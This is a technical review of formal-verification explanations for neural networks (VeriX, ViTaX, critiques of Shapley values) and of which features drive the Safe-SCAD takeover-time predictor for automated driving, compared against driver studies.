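1. Choose the next feature and let it vary, together with all the features freed so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether the class is constant under these changes.
3. If the verifier proves it, leave the feature free. If it returns a counterexample, fix the feature again for good.
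4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

This takes one verifier call per feature, so the takeover-time predictor needs 25 calls, or at most 100 queries if each of the four rival classes needs its own. One pass is enough because the set of free features only grows, so a counterexample that stopped the algorithm from freeing a feature remains a counterexample after it frees others.

The result depends on the order in which features are freed. In the small network with ε = 0.3, freeing x1 first leaves {x2} as the fixed set, and freeing x2 first leaves {x1}. Ignatiev and colleagues give a similar example, a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if neither is positive and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it outputs 1, and either number alone guarantees that output. With 25 features, a prediction could in principle have up to 5,200,300 minimal sets, so a feature's absence from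 one of them doesn't mean the feature is unimportant.

Minimal sets can also differ in size. Suppose the margin is 0.5, and the worst permitted changes in three features lower it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.15. If the algorithm frees the first feature, it has to fix the other two. If it starts with the feature that lowers the margin least, it has to fix only the first.

Finding the smallest possible set of fixed features is much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues' method collects counterexamples, each of which shows that at least one of the features it changed must be fixed. The method picks the smallest set that includes at least one changed feature from every counterexample, then tests that set with the verifier. If the verifier finds a new counterexample, the method adds it to the collection and picks again. In the worst case, the number of verifier calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

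### VeriX

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) apply the deletion algorithm to image networks, with Marabou as the verifier. Their main addition is a fast way to choose the order in which to free the pixels. They set each pixel to zero or invert it, and record how far the score of the predicted class falls. They then free the pixels from least to most sensitive, so that the early ones use up little of the margin. This order is the best possible when the losses add up, as in the example with three features, but interactions can make another order better.

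The researchers compared this order with a random one, and compared VeriX with two sampling methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for sets of image segments that almost always preserve the prediction. Pixels outside the set could change by 5% for handwritten digits and by 0.5% for traffic signs.

| Method | Pixels in the set, digits | Time, digits | Pixels in the set, signs | Time, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
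| VeriX, sensitivity order | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| VeriX, sensitivity order, incomplete verifier | 331 | 106 s | 385 | 858 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

The sensitivity order shrank the sets by 39% for digits but only 7% for signs. The researchers also pasted Anchors' sets onto other images to test whether the prediction stayed the same. Over 1,000 attempts per image, only 37 of 100 sets for digits and 15 of 100 for signs preserved the prediction every time. That test allowed far larger changes than the 5% and 0.5% in VeriX's proofs, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

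The incomplete verifier calculates bounds without splitting cases, so it sometimes returns "unknown". VeriX then fixes the pixel, as it does after a counterexample. The set is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes a successor, VeriX+, that finds smaller sets in less time.

VeriX also works for networks that output a number, if the user sets how far the output may change. Wu and colleagues tried it on TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway from a 27-by-54-pixel camera image. The fixed pixels traced the centreline and a more distant line, and also included an empty area at the bottom, where the absence of a line is informative. They therefore suggest that moderate changes, such as different brightness in different weather, would not endanger taxiing. The proofs don't support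 this, because weather would also change the brightness of the fixed pixels.

### ViTaX

VeriX guards against a change to any other class, even when the confusion would be harmless. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which focuses on one dangerous class. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is in more danger than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. For the takeover-time predictor, the dangerous error would be to put a slow driver in the fastest class.

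ViTaX works as follows:

1. Calculate the slope of the dangerous class's score in each feature at the input, and rank the features from the steepest slope to the flattest.
2. Free the first half of the ranking, fix the rest, and ask the verifier whether the original class is certain to score higher than the dangerous one.
3. If the verifier proves it, try a longer section from the top of the ranking. Otherwise try a shorter one.
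4. Continue by bisection, and return the longest section that the verifier has proved safe.

For 25 features, this takes about five calls instead of 25. ViTaX returns the features that may change, the opposite of what VeriX returns. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 correctly classified images of each kind.

| | ViTaX, digits | VeriX, digits | ViTaX, signs | VeriX, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
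| Features in the set | 121 | 472 | 31 | 765 |
| Time | 12 s | 700 s | 47 s | 1,536 s |
| Fidelity | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Robustness | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Fidelity measures how much the worst permitted change to the set raises the dangerous class's score, with a penalty if other classes overtake it. To measure robustness, the researchers kept the set unchanged, replaced everything else with parts of images from the dangerous class, and counted how often the network avoided that class. On the traffic signs, the network predicted the dangerous class in 30% of the trials, but the proofs do not cover such replacements.

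ViTaX is clearly faster, but the comparison of set sizes is misleading. Wang and colleagues count a small set as an advantage for both methods. A small VeriX set is an advantage because more pixels may then vary, but a small ViTaX set means that the verifier has proved fewer changes safe. On a smaller digit network, an exact solver gave sets of 130 features and an approximate one gave 111. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximate solver may force the search towards a more critical set. A simpler explanation is that the approximate solver could not prove as many changes safe.

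The pictures are easier to interpret. When the dangerous class for a "straight ahead" sign was "turn right" or "turn left", ViTaX marked the side of the shaft where the turn arrow's head would be. For TaxiNet, the team reports only pictures, without measurements of accuracy or speed. The marked area moved from the white lines near the centre to features further ahead as the researchers asked about larger shifts in the output.

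Each guarantee covers one input, one set of features, one dangerous class and one ε. If the features in the set change by at most ε each and all the others stay fixed, the dangerous class can't score higher than the original one, but a third class still might. Wang and colleagues sometimes write that the original classification persists, which the method doesn't prove, though they acknowledge this limitation. For the predictor, a proof that "slowest" can't become "fastest" wouldn't rule out a change to the second-fastest class, which is nearly as dangerous.

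The test in step 2 is also stricter than necessary. It compares the original class's lowest possible score with the dangerous class's highest, even if the two occur at different inputs. Suppose the scores are 2 + z and 1 + z, respectively, with z between −1 and 1. The original class's score is always higher by 1, but its lowest value is 1 and the dangerous class's highest is 2, so the test fails even though a direct check of the difference between the scores would pass.

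Another weakness is that ViTaX considers only sets that begin at the top of the ranking. At the input (0.9, 0.5), x1 has the steepest slope in the small network, and raising it by 0.2 changes the class. ViTaX would therefore return an empty set, although x2 can safely change by 0.2. The deletion algorithm would free x2.

### Bisection with an incomplete verifier

Bisection is valid only if the verifier proves every section of the ranking up to some length and none beyond it. Wang and colleagues show that the possible outputs for a shorter section are always among those for a longer one, so the shorter section is safe whenever the longer one is. A sound verifier that always reaches an answer therefore meets the condition, and their proof that ViTaX finds the longest safe section assumes such a verifier.

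Most of their experiments used solvers that can return "unknown", which ViTaX treats as "not safe". The true pattern still holds, but the verifier's answers may not follow it. Take a network with two features and the margin

m = 1.3 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 1), where z = x1 + x2

Suppose x1 can move by 0.5 in either direction from the input (−0.1, 0), while x2 can only rise by 0.5 because its sensor is already at its lowest reading. The second neuron is then always active, which gives m = 0.3 + ReLU(z) − z. This is never below 0.3, so the two features are safe together.

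Now suppose the verifier replaces ReLU(z) with a straight line below it. A common rule uses zero if the range of z extends further below zero than above it, and z otherwise. With only x1 free, z runs from −0.6 to 0.4 and the line is zero. The bound is 0.3 − z, which falls to −0.1, so the verifier returns "unknown". With both features free, z runs from −0.6 to 0.9, the line is z, and the bound is 0.3. The verifier can prove the larger set safe but not the smaller one. Bisection tries x1 alone, gets "unknown", and returns an empty set without testing both features together.

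Even with this error, ViTaX only returns a set that the verifier has proved safe, but the set may not be the longest possible. Some incomplete methods avoid the irregular pattern. With plain interval arithmetic, for instance, the bounds can only get looser as the region grows, so bisection at least finds the longest section that the method can prove safe. Time limits can bring the irregular pattern back. For a network with 25 features, the engineer could test all 25 lengths.

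For their larger networks, with up to 693,802 parameters, Wang and colleagues used a solver called CP-Star, which took less than 70 seconds per image. They credit the solver to a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so these results may not be strict proofs.

### The logical critique of Shapley scores

Sufficient sets can also be used to judge attribution scores. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute score.

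Two features are enough to show how this can happen. Number the predictor's classes from 0 (fastest) to 4 (slowest), and suppose a model has two features that are each 0 or 1, with all four inputs equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). As long as x2 is 1, the class is 1 whatever the value of x1, so {x2} is the only minimal sufficient set and x1 is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only x1 is known, and 1 when x2 or both are known. Averaging over both orders of learning the features gives these Shapley values:

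φ1 = ½·[(0.5 − 1.5) + (1 − 1)] = −0.5

φ2 = ½·[(1 − 1.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit and the only relevant one gets none. Exact computation is no remedy, because these scores are exact.

One reply is that averaging class numbers makes little sense. If the output is instead 1 when the class stays the same and 0 when it changes, the scores become 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, as the critics would want. This change doesn't always work, however. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, some true-or-false function gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score and a relevant feature a score of zero. A related construction uses a switch that selects between two identical functions, each with its own copy of the features. When both copies have the same values, the effects of the switch cancel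 out and its score is zero, even though it belongs to a minimal sufficient set with features from the copy it selects.

Others might object that SHAP and sufficient sets measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that the irrelevant features in its examples can have the largest scores even though they also play no part in producing adversarial examples. It adds that such cases contradict earlier claims about Shapley values, such as the claim that features with identical influence receive equal scores.

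The objection is right about what a score means, since −0.5 correctly reflects that learning x1 first lowers the expected class from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example. But the critics are right that the scores can mislead in practice, because an engineer who relied on them to protect this prediction would improve the wrong sensor. Logical relevance can also mislead an engineer. In the small network with ε = 0.4, {x2} is the only minimal sufficient set, so x1 counts as irrelevant. But an error in x1 still reduces the change in x2 needed to alter the class, and the joint δ remains 0.275.

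### Groups in tree ensembles

Each sufficient set applies to one input. An engineer might also want to know whether a group of features can change the prediction anywhere in the input space, and in how much of that space. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, answer both questions for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Such a model is sensitive to a group if there are two inputs that differ only in that group's features, and by a limited amount, but whose outputs differ by more than a stated gap. The same definition can express fairness, with race or gender as the group.

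Earlier tools for tree ensembles searched for one such pair, which is already an NP-hard problem. A single pair may be a rare exception, so Naik and colleagues count the affected parts of the input space instead. Each tree compares single features with fixed thresholds, which together divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, each with a constant output. Their program, XCount, estimates how many boxes have a partner that differs only in the chosen group and has a sufficiently different output. It splits the task into overlapping parts and combines their counts, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a stated level of confidence. On 3,194 test problems, with 10 to 100 trees each, it was about ten times as fast as general counting tools. The count fell when the researchers used regularisation, a training technique that discourages overly complex models.

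Neural networks have only a partial equivalent. Naik and colleagues cite verifiers that search a network's whole input space for two similar inputs with different predictions. They also cite a method that estimates the percentage of inputs for which a network is provably fair or unfair, but it stops after a limited number of steps and leaves the remaining inputs undecided. XCount's approach doesn't carry over directly, because the linear pieces of a ReLU network have slanted borders and the output varies within each piece.

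For the takeover-time predictor, an engineer could at least search for a single pair of inputs by giving a verifier two copies of the network, with 100 hidden neurons in all, that receive the same values for every feature outside the group. The query would need to specify a clear difference in the scores. Otherwise, almost any group that the network uses would fail, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

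## Which features dominate the takeover-time predictor, and whether the measures agree

The published rankings of the takeover-time predictor's features come from a verifier and three attribution methods, and they treat each feature separately. They can be used to compare two of the four views on a real network. Grese and Pasareanu write that δ also gives some insight into a feature's importance. If so, the features with the smallest δ should tend to have the highest attribution scores. An engineer would also hope that the features that influence the network's predictions are related to what slows drivers down.

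### The ranking by minimum perturbation

Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian used Marabou to search for the δ of each of the 25 features at about 2,500 inputs. The predictor was most sensitive to ManualWheel, which had the smallest δ on average, and least sensitive to FixationX, which had the largest. The names suggest that ManualWheel is the angle of the physical steering wheel and AutoWheel is the angle the automation chooses. FixationX is presumably the horizontal position of the point the driver is looking at.

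The experiment suggests a plausible reason why ManualWheel matters, which verification alone can't provide. Participants took over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel, so those whose hands were already there could press them sooner. For the same experiment, Pakdamanian and colleagues list steering angles from −180° to 114°, a far wider range than a car needs to keep its lane on a highway. Some participants were probably holding or turning the wheel while the car drove itself, and a network could learn to associate this with a fast takeover. This is conjecture, and testing it would require a record of participants' hand positions.

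The result for FixationX is more surprising. The tablet stood to the right of the steering wheel, so one might expect the horizontal direction of a driver's gaze to indicate whether the driver was reading. The eye-tracking glasses may explain this result. Pakdamanian and colleagues give gaze positions on a 1920 by 1080 grid, which may be the picture from a camera in the glasses. Such a camera turns with the head, so a driver who turns to face the tablet would have a gaze position near the middle of the picture, just like a driver who faces the road. Another possible explanation is that other eye-tracking features already contain the same information.

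These rankings use standardised units, so they don't by themselves show which sensor most needs improving. Suppose δ is 0.1 for the steering angle and 0.5 for pupil diameter, but the steering sensor is never off by more than 0.01 units and the eye tracker may be off by 0.6. Only the eye tracker's error can then alter the prediction, even though the network is five times as sensitive to the steering angle. To find the sensor that most needs improving, an engineer has to divide each sensor's largest error by the feature's δ.

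Averaging δ over many inputs can also hide the inputs where a feature is most sensitive. A feature with a δ of 0.05 at one input in ten and 1 at the rest has a mean δ of 0.905, so it looks far less sensitive than a feature with a δ of 0.3 everywhere. For a safety argument, the smallest values matter more than the mean, because an error of 0.1 could alter one prediction in ten through the first feature and none through the second.

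Inputs at which no change in the feature alters the class cause a further problem, because their δ is infinite. A search by bisection needs an outer limit, and the analyst must either record these inputs at the limit or leave them out. Take one feature with a δ of 0.4 at every input, and another with a δ of 0.2 at half the inputs and no change of class at the other half. The second feature's mean depends on the analyst's choice:

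| Treatment of inputs with no change of class | Mean δ of the second feature | More sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|
| left out | 0.2 | second |
| recorded at a limit of 0.5 | 0.35 | second |
| recorded at a limit of 1 | 0.6 | first |

Small differences between two features' mean values therefore deserve little weight. The gap between ManualWheel and FixationX, which are at opposite ends of the ranking, is more informative.

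The choice of inputs matters too. To verify the latest version of the network, the Carnegie Mellon University group in the Safe-SCAD project combined the training and test data and removed the cases that the network had predicted wrongly, according to the group's code repository, *scad_tot*. This makes sense for a robustness proof, since proving that an error is stable has little value. But wrong predictions probably lie closer to the class boundaries, so leaving them out would tend to raise the mean δ. The same filtering isn't possible in a car, because it isn't known which predictions are wrong.

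### The cost of the analysis

Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian report that the search takes an average of 36.4 seconds for one feature and 15.7 minutes for all 25 features of an input. At that rate, 2,500 inputs take about 27 days of computing. The 62,500 searches are independent, so 100 processors could finish them in less than seven hours. CMU offers a packaged version of the code, intended mostly for running in the cloud.

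The 2021 paper also describes an asymmetric test, which found a difference between steering left and steering right. It gives the number of inputs tested as "2500k", which is almost certainly a misprint for about 2,500. Testing 2.5 million inputs at 15.7 minutes each would have taken about 75 years on one processor, and the whole experiment produced only about 2 million observations.

Much of this computing time comes from using a general-purpose verifier. A simpler program could find the exact δ by following at most 5,016 linear pieces. If this took a hundredth of a second per feature, all 2 million observations would take about six days on one processor. A verifier could also save time by reusing results as the bisection narrows, because a combination of active and inactive neurons that is impossible in one interval is also impossible in every smaller interval inside it.

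Adding more inputs would not increase the evidence proportionally. The experiment had only 765 takeover requests, so 2,500 inputs average at least three per request, and inputs from the same ten seconds are usually very similar. All the inputs come from 17 people. Calculating the ranking separately for each participant would reveal more about how far it holds for other drivers than adding inputs would.

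### The attribution study

In 2022, the Safe-SCAD project reported a second ranking, based on SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The researchers applied each method to 3,000 samples and counted how often each feature scored in the top five. FixationSeq, FixationStart and ManualWheel ranked high with all three methods, while ManualBrake ranked high only with LIME.

If the scores were random, each of the 25 features would reach the top five in about 600 of the 3,000 samples, so only counts well above 600 mean much. The counts also leave out the size of the scores. Suppose one feature always comes fifth with 2% of the credit, and another has 90% of the credit in a fifth of the samples and none in the rest. The first reaches the top five in all 3,000 samples and the second in only 600, but the second has the higher average share, 18% compared with 2%.

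The result for ManualBrake could come from the way LIME handles a feature that rarely changes. While the car drives itself, the driver has little reason to touch the brake. Suppose the driver presses it in 5% of the samples, and pressing it lowers the predicted class's score by 1, whatever the other features are. With so many identical values, LIME can't form four equal bins, so it uses two, "not pressed" and "pressed". When the driver isn't braking, LIME compares the two bins and gives the brake an importance of about 1. SHAP compares the same sample's class score with the average, which is only 0.05 lower, so it gives the brake an importance of 0.05. Integrated Gradients also gives 0.05 if the baseline is the average input and the effect is linear.

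In this example, the brake could be in LIME's top five for all 3,000 samples, but in SHAP's top five for only the 150 in which the driver is braking. Both rankings would be correct, because LIME's score describes what would happen if the driver braked, while SHAP's reflects how unusual it is that the driver isn't braking. Whether this explains the real result depends on how often ManualBrake varied in the samples, which is easy to check in the data.

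The high ranks of FixationSeq and FixationStart also need an explanation. A fixation is a short period when the eyes rest on one point. Judging by their names, the two features are probably the current fixation's number in the sequence and its start time. Pakdamanian and colleagues list DeepTake's fixation sequence feature as ranging from 1 to 2,500. People make about three fixations per second, or about 30 in a ten-second window. Reaching 2,500 would take about 14 minutes, which is roughly as long as one trial could have lasted, since the whole session of three trials took about an hour.

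FixationSeq may therefore indicate how far into the trial the driver is. This could itself affect takeover time, because drivers get faster with practice or slower with fatigue. But the network might also use FixationSeq to recognise particular requests. If observations from one request were in both the training data and the test data, a network could score well by memorising, for example, that the request at fixation 1,400 had a slow response. Pakdamanian and colleagues prevented this in DeepTake's cross-validation by keeping each participant's data in one group. An engineer would want to know whether the takeover-time predictor had the same protection.

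A clock like this would also cause problems on the road. If it started counting at the beginning of a journey, its value would exceed the range of the training data after about 15 minutes.

The attribution study and the formal analysis may not have used the same network. CMU refers to the "latest version" of its model, so the group evidently trained more than one. Two networks with the same inputs and similar accuracy can rely on different features, especially when several features carry the same information. If the networks differ, agreement between the two studies would be slightly more impressive, because it would have held after retraining, but disagreement would be harder to interpret.

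### Retraining without selected features

The Safe-SCAD researchers also retrained the network without some of its features. Dropping FixationDuration, RangeW or AutoWheel reduced accuracy only slightly. Pakdamanian and colleagues had already planned in 2021 to use sensitivity analysis, LIME and SHAP to find features that could be removed from DeepTake.

Retraining without a feature tests whether a network can be as accurate without it, while δ and attribution scores measure how an existing network uses it. If two sensors always give the same reading, a network may depend entirely on one of them and have a small δ for it, yet a new network trained without that sensor could use the other and be just as accurate. AutoWheel may be an example, because the angle the automation chooses depends largely on the road's shape and the car's position, which other inputs may also reflect.

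For the same reason, the result for one feature at a time doesn't justify dropping all three. Two features may substitute for each other, so that the network can lose either one but not both. A network with fewer inputs would still have some safety advantages, because fewer sensors could fail and a verifier would have fewer dimensions to search. However, it would need new proofs.

Small losses of accuracy from removing a feature are also hard to measure with so little data. If the test set contained 15% of the 765 requests, as in DeepTake, it had about 115. An accuracy of 86% would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, even if all the requests were independent. Comparing two networks on the same requests is more precise, but could still miss a loss of one or two points.

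### What affected the drivers in the simulator

To find out what affected the drivers rather than the network, Pakdamanian and colleagues fitted mixed regression models to the takeover times and to the quality of the steering afterwards. Mixed models account for each participant contributing many takeovers. An F value compares the variation linked to a factor with the variation that remains unexplained, so a higher value is stronger evidence of an effect.

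| Factor | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation sequence | 35.87 | below 0.001 |
| Secondary task | 13.58 | below 0.001 |
| Speed | 13.06 | below 0.001 |
| Brake and throttle angles | 3.05 | 0.085 |

In further tests, using the tablet and reading articles had a stronger effect than talking to the experimenter. Each F value in the first three rows covers takeover time and quality together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is on takeover time. The F value for the pedals covers takeover time alone.

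A p value of 0.085 neither establishes an effect of the pedal angles nor rules one out. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that the drivers had little need for the pedals because the road was empty and nobody told them how to respond. A simpler explanation is that the experiment stopped timing the takeover when the participant pressed the two buttons on the wheel, which took hands but not feet. This also fits the predictor's sensitivity to ManualWheel.

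The evidence for the secondary task is the most useful for design because the researchers assigned the tasks and balanced their order, so differences between the tasks are unlikely to come from differences between the drivers. The researchers did not assign the fixation sequence, and if it reflects time within the trial, its effect may come from practice. In that case, changing how a driver's eyes move would not change takeover time.

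### Evidence from other studies

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, which DeepTake cites, gives the broadest view of takeover time. Its statistical model included the level of automation, the type of alarm, the type of secondary task, whether the driver was holding something, the urgency of the situation and the presence of other road users. The predictor's 25 inputs include hardly any of these.

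In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained a machine learning model on the same collection of studies. They used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The data consisted of 519 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and 18 variables. They excluded the 19.8-second response to a countdown as an outlier, which left no average above 8.7 seconds.

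They then ranked the variables with SHAP and added them to the model one at a time in order of importance. Urgency ranked first, and with it alone the model had a root-mean-square error of 1.12 seconds. The model performed best with seven of the 18 variables. The SHAP scores are in seconds, so they are easier to interpret than scores for a class.

Ayoub and colleagues also summarise earlier findings on individual factors:

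- An extra second between the alarm and a possible collision makes drivers take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer, perhaps because they use some of the additional time. The effect may disappear when the time is very short.
- Visual tasks slow drivers down, while listening tasks have little effect. A device in the hand causes a longer delay than one in a holder.
- Drivers get faster after several takeovers. A model by Gold and colleagues, which used 753 takeovers in six simulator experiments, included repetition as one of its five predictors.
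- Results for age and mental workload are inconsistent. Some studies found that a higher workload delayed steering but not braking.

The effect of repetition makes the practice explanation for FixationSeq more believable. The other findings could hardly show up in the simulator data behind the predictor, because the experiment kept most of these factors constant, including the sound of the alarm, the empty road and the drivers' age group. The alarm's lead of about 13 seconds counts as medium urgency in the classification that Ayoub and colleagues use. Some hazards came without an alarm, but DeepTake excludes the type of alarm from the inputs because the car couldn't know it in advance.

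A network can't learn the effect of something that never changes in its training data, so urgency could be the strongest influence on takeover time in general and still have no influence on this predictor. The meta-analysis uses averages for whole groups of participants, so it can't show whether one driver's gaze or grip on the wheel affects that driver's next takeover.

A study in real cars provides some evidence about individual drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls* (Rangesh, Deo and colleagues, 2021), 89 people drove a Tesla Model S with its autopilot on while they texted, read, counted coins or did other tasks. Cameras filmed their eyes, hands and feet during 1,375 takeovers. The paper defines takeover time as the time until the driver's eyes were on the road, at least one hand was back on the steering wheel and a foot was on a pedal.

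Getting the hands back on the wheel was usually the slowest part of a takeover. Texting, phone calls, reading and counting coins led to longer takeover times than talking to a passenger or using the car's built-in screen. Drivers with closed eyes took over quickly, but only because they were pretending to be asleep.

The researchers then trained a network on different combinations of camera features and concluded that the hands were the most informative, followed by the feet and the gaze. Knowing what the driver was holding was particularly useful, because it gives the best clue to the secondary task. They suggest that gaze adds less because nearly everyone looks at the road first, so the time until the eyes return varies little.

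This ranking is less clear than it sounds, because the predictor's average error in takeover time was between 0.88 and 0.90 seconds with any one of the three groups of features alone. With all the features together, the error fell to 0.79 seconds. The hand features therefore helped mainly in combination with others, an effect that a test of single features can miss.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also combines XGBoost with SHAP, but includes information that sensors don't record directly. It distinguishes the time to press a button from the time to look back at the road and the time to take control consciously. For the button press, which is closest to the measure in the predictor's simulator, adding data on situational awareness (how well drivers understand what is happening around them) cut the root-mean-square error from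 0.685 to 0.622, or 9%. Adding data on drivers' spare mental capacity instead cut it by only 3%.

### Where the measures agree

| Evidence | What it measures | Strongest results | Weak or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, 2021 | mean δ in the predictor | ManualWheel | FixationX |
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients, 2022 | times in the top five | FixationSeq, FixationStart, ManualWheel | ManualBrake not ranked high |
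| LIME, 2022 | times in the top five | the same three features and ManualBrake | |
| Retraining, 2022 | accuracy lost without a feature | | FixationDuration, RangeW, AutoWheel |
| Regression by Pakdamanian and colleagues | effect on drivers in the simulator | fixation sequence, secondary task, speed | pedal angles |
| Meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues | effect across 129 studies | urgency, handheld devices, type of alarm | |
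| Ayoub and colleagues | SHAP scores for average takeover times | urgency | |
| Rangesh and colleagues | prediction error in real cars | hands and the objects in them | gaze added least |
| *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* | prediction error for the button press | situational awareness | spare capacity added little |

The measures agree most clearly on ManualWheel. It has the smallest mean δ and ranks high with all three attribution methods, even though these methods make different comparisons. It also has a plausible link to hand position, which mattered in the real cars. However, one shared feature is limited evidence that the rankings agree in general. If the verifier's top feature were chosen at random from the 25, it would still have a 12% chance of being one of the three that the attribution methods agreed on.

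The three attribution methods and the regression all support the importance of FixationSeq. But the regression and the network use data from the same 17 people in the same simulator. If the order of events in that experiment affected takeover times, both would reflect that effect, and neither could show that it matters elsewhere. A new experiment with longer trials, or with the fixation count reset at random moments, would be a better test than another attribution method.

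The disagreement about ManualBrake is probably less important than it looks, because two of the three attribution methods don't rank it high and the regression doesn't establish an effect of the pedals on takeover time. LIME's result is still worth taking seriously. If the brake rarely changes but has a large effect when it does, a faulty brake sensor could alter predictions in ways that an average over normal driving wouldn't show. Checking the δ of ManualBrake at the inputs where LIME ranks it highest would settle this.

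Speed, by contrast, had a clear effect in the regression but isn't one of the three features that all the attribution methods ranked high. The network may get the same information from other features, or the effect on drivers may be too small to change many predicted classes. The regression also covers steering quality, which speed could easily affect more strongly.

The largest difference between what affects the network's predictions and what affects drivers is the secondary task. It affected takeovers in the simulator, in the real cars and in the meta-analysis, but it isn't among the predictor's 25 inputs, so no ranking of this network's features could show its effect, however accurate. DeepTake does have the secondary task as an input, so the same analysis of that network could at least show how much its predictions depend on it.

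The task may still influence the predictor indirectly. Someone reading moves their eyes differently from someone talking, and someone texting has no free hand for the wheel. Some of the measured importance of FixationSeq, FixationStart and ManualWheel may therefore reflect the task. Researchers could test this by adding the task to the inputs, retraining the network and checking whether these three features fall in the rankings. If they do, the original network has been using them as proxies for the task, and they could indicate the wrong task when a driver reads from a screen on the windscreen or dictates a message with both hands on the wheel.

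## What the sensitivity results reveal about the predictor, and what they miss

The best evidence that verifying the takeover-time predictor was worthwhile is that the network responds differently to left and right. Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian tested increases and decreases separately and found that the network was more sensitive to negative than to positive changes in CurrentWheel, presumably the car's actual steering angle. They attribute this to the simulator, which always put the obstacle on the right.

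Drivers who always meet the obstacle on the right learn to swerve left. The steering angles that Pakdamanian and colleagues list from the same experiment range from −180° to 114°, which fits this explanation if negative angles mean left. A network trained on such data could associate a wheel turned left with a particular takeover time, which would be a mistake on roads where obstacles appear on both sides.

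DeepTake's inputs end at the takeover request, so they exclude the swerve that follows. If the takeover-time predictor uses the same windows, the obstacle's position could affect CurrentWheel only if drivers began to steer before the alarm, perhaps because they had seen the obstacle or knew where to expect it. The tablet on the driver's right may also have contributed, because someone using it probably had only the left hand free to hold the wheel. Trials with the tablet on the left, and others with the obstacle on the left, would show which caused the asymmetry. An effect of the tablet might carry over to real cars with a screen on the right, but an effect of the obstacle's position would not.

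Accuracy on data from the same simulator can't reveal this kind of bias. Suppose a network predicts "fast" whenever the wheel is turned left, and this rule is right 90% of the time in the simulator because every obstacle there is on the right. Its accuracy on test data from the simulator is also 90%. If half the obstacles on real roads are on the left, and the rule is right for only 10% of those and 90% of the rest, its accuracy on the road is 50%. A larger test set from the simulator wouldn't help, because it would still contain no obstacles on the left.

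The verifier found the asymmetry, but people who knew the simulator had to recognise it as a bias. They could because there is no obvious reason for left and right to differ. For speed or pupil diameter, nobody would expect an increase and a decrease to have equal effects, so a similar bias could go unnoticed. Finding the asymmetry probably didn't require a verifier. A plot of the network's scores against the steering angle at a few hundred inputs would have shown a strong asymmetry, but it would not have proved that the class stays the same between the plotted points.

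### How small the safe changes are

Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian also measured robustness with all 25 features free to change at once. The values of δ are in standardised units.

| Change of class | Inputs tested | Average δ | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the predicted class to any other | about 2,500 | 0.0265 | 0.00011 |
| from "slow" to "fast" | 500 | 0.074 | 0.0013 |

To compare these values with sensor errors, an engineer needs each feature's standard deviation. Pakdamanian and colleagues give only the features' ranges, but a standard deviation can't exceed half the range. That bound gives an upper limit on the physical size of each δ, assuming that the predictor's data cover the same ranges as DeepTake's.

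| | Steering angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −180° to 114° | 0 to 55 mph |
| Largest possible standard deviation | 147° | 27.5 mph |
| Any change of class, average | at most 3.9° | at most 0.73 mph |
| Any change of class, smallest | at most 0.016° | at most 0.003 mph |
| "Slow" to "fast", average | at most 10.9° | at most 2.0 mph |
| "Slow" to "fast", smallest | at most 0.19° | at most 0.036 mph |

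The true values are probably much lower, since a steering wheel rarely turns far on a highway. With a standard deviation of 15°, the average δ of 0.0265 would be only 0.4° of steering.

Even a perfect speed sensor can give an out-of-date reading. The simulator recorded the vehicle's state 20 times per second, so a reading can be a twentieth of a second old. A car slowing gently, at one metre per second squared, loses about 0.11 mph in that time. This change in speed is larger than the smallest δ in both tests, even at their upper limits. If the standard deviation of speed were 4 mph, the change would also roughly match the average δ of 0.0265.

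However, δ describes the worst case, in which every feature changes in the direction that reduces the margin. Independent sensor errors partly cancel out. If the margin were linear and equally steep in all 25 features, errors spread evenly up to ±δ would typically move it by only about a ninth of the amount needed to change the class. To change the class about one time in six, the errors would have to be about 8.7 times as large, or 0.23 units for the average input. The average δ of 0.0265 is therefore a poor estimate of the error at which the predictor starts to fail in practice, although it is the right figure for a guarantee.

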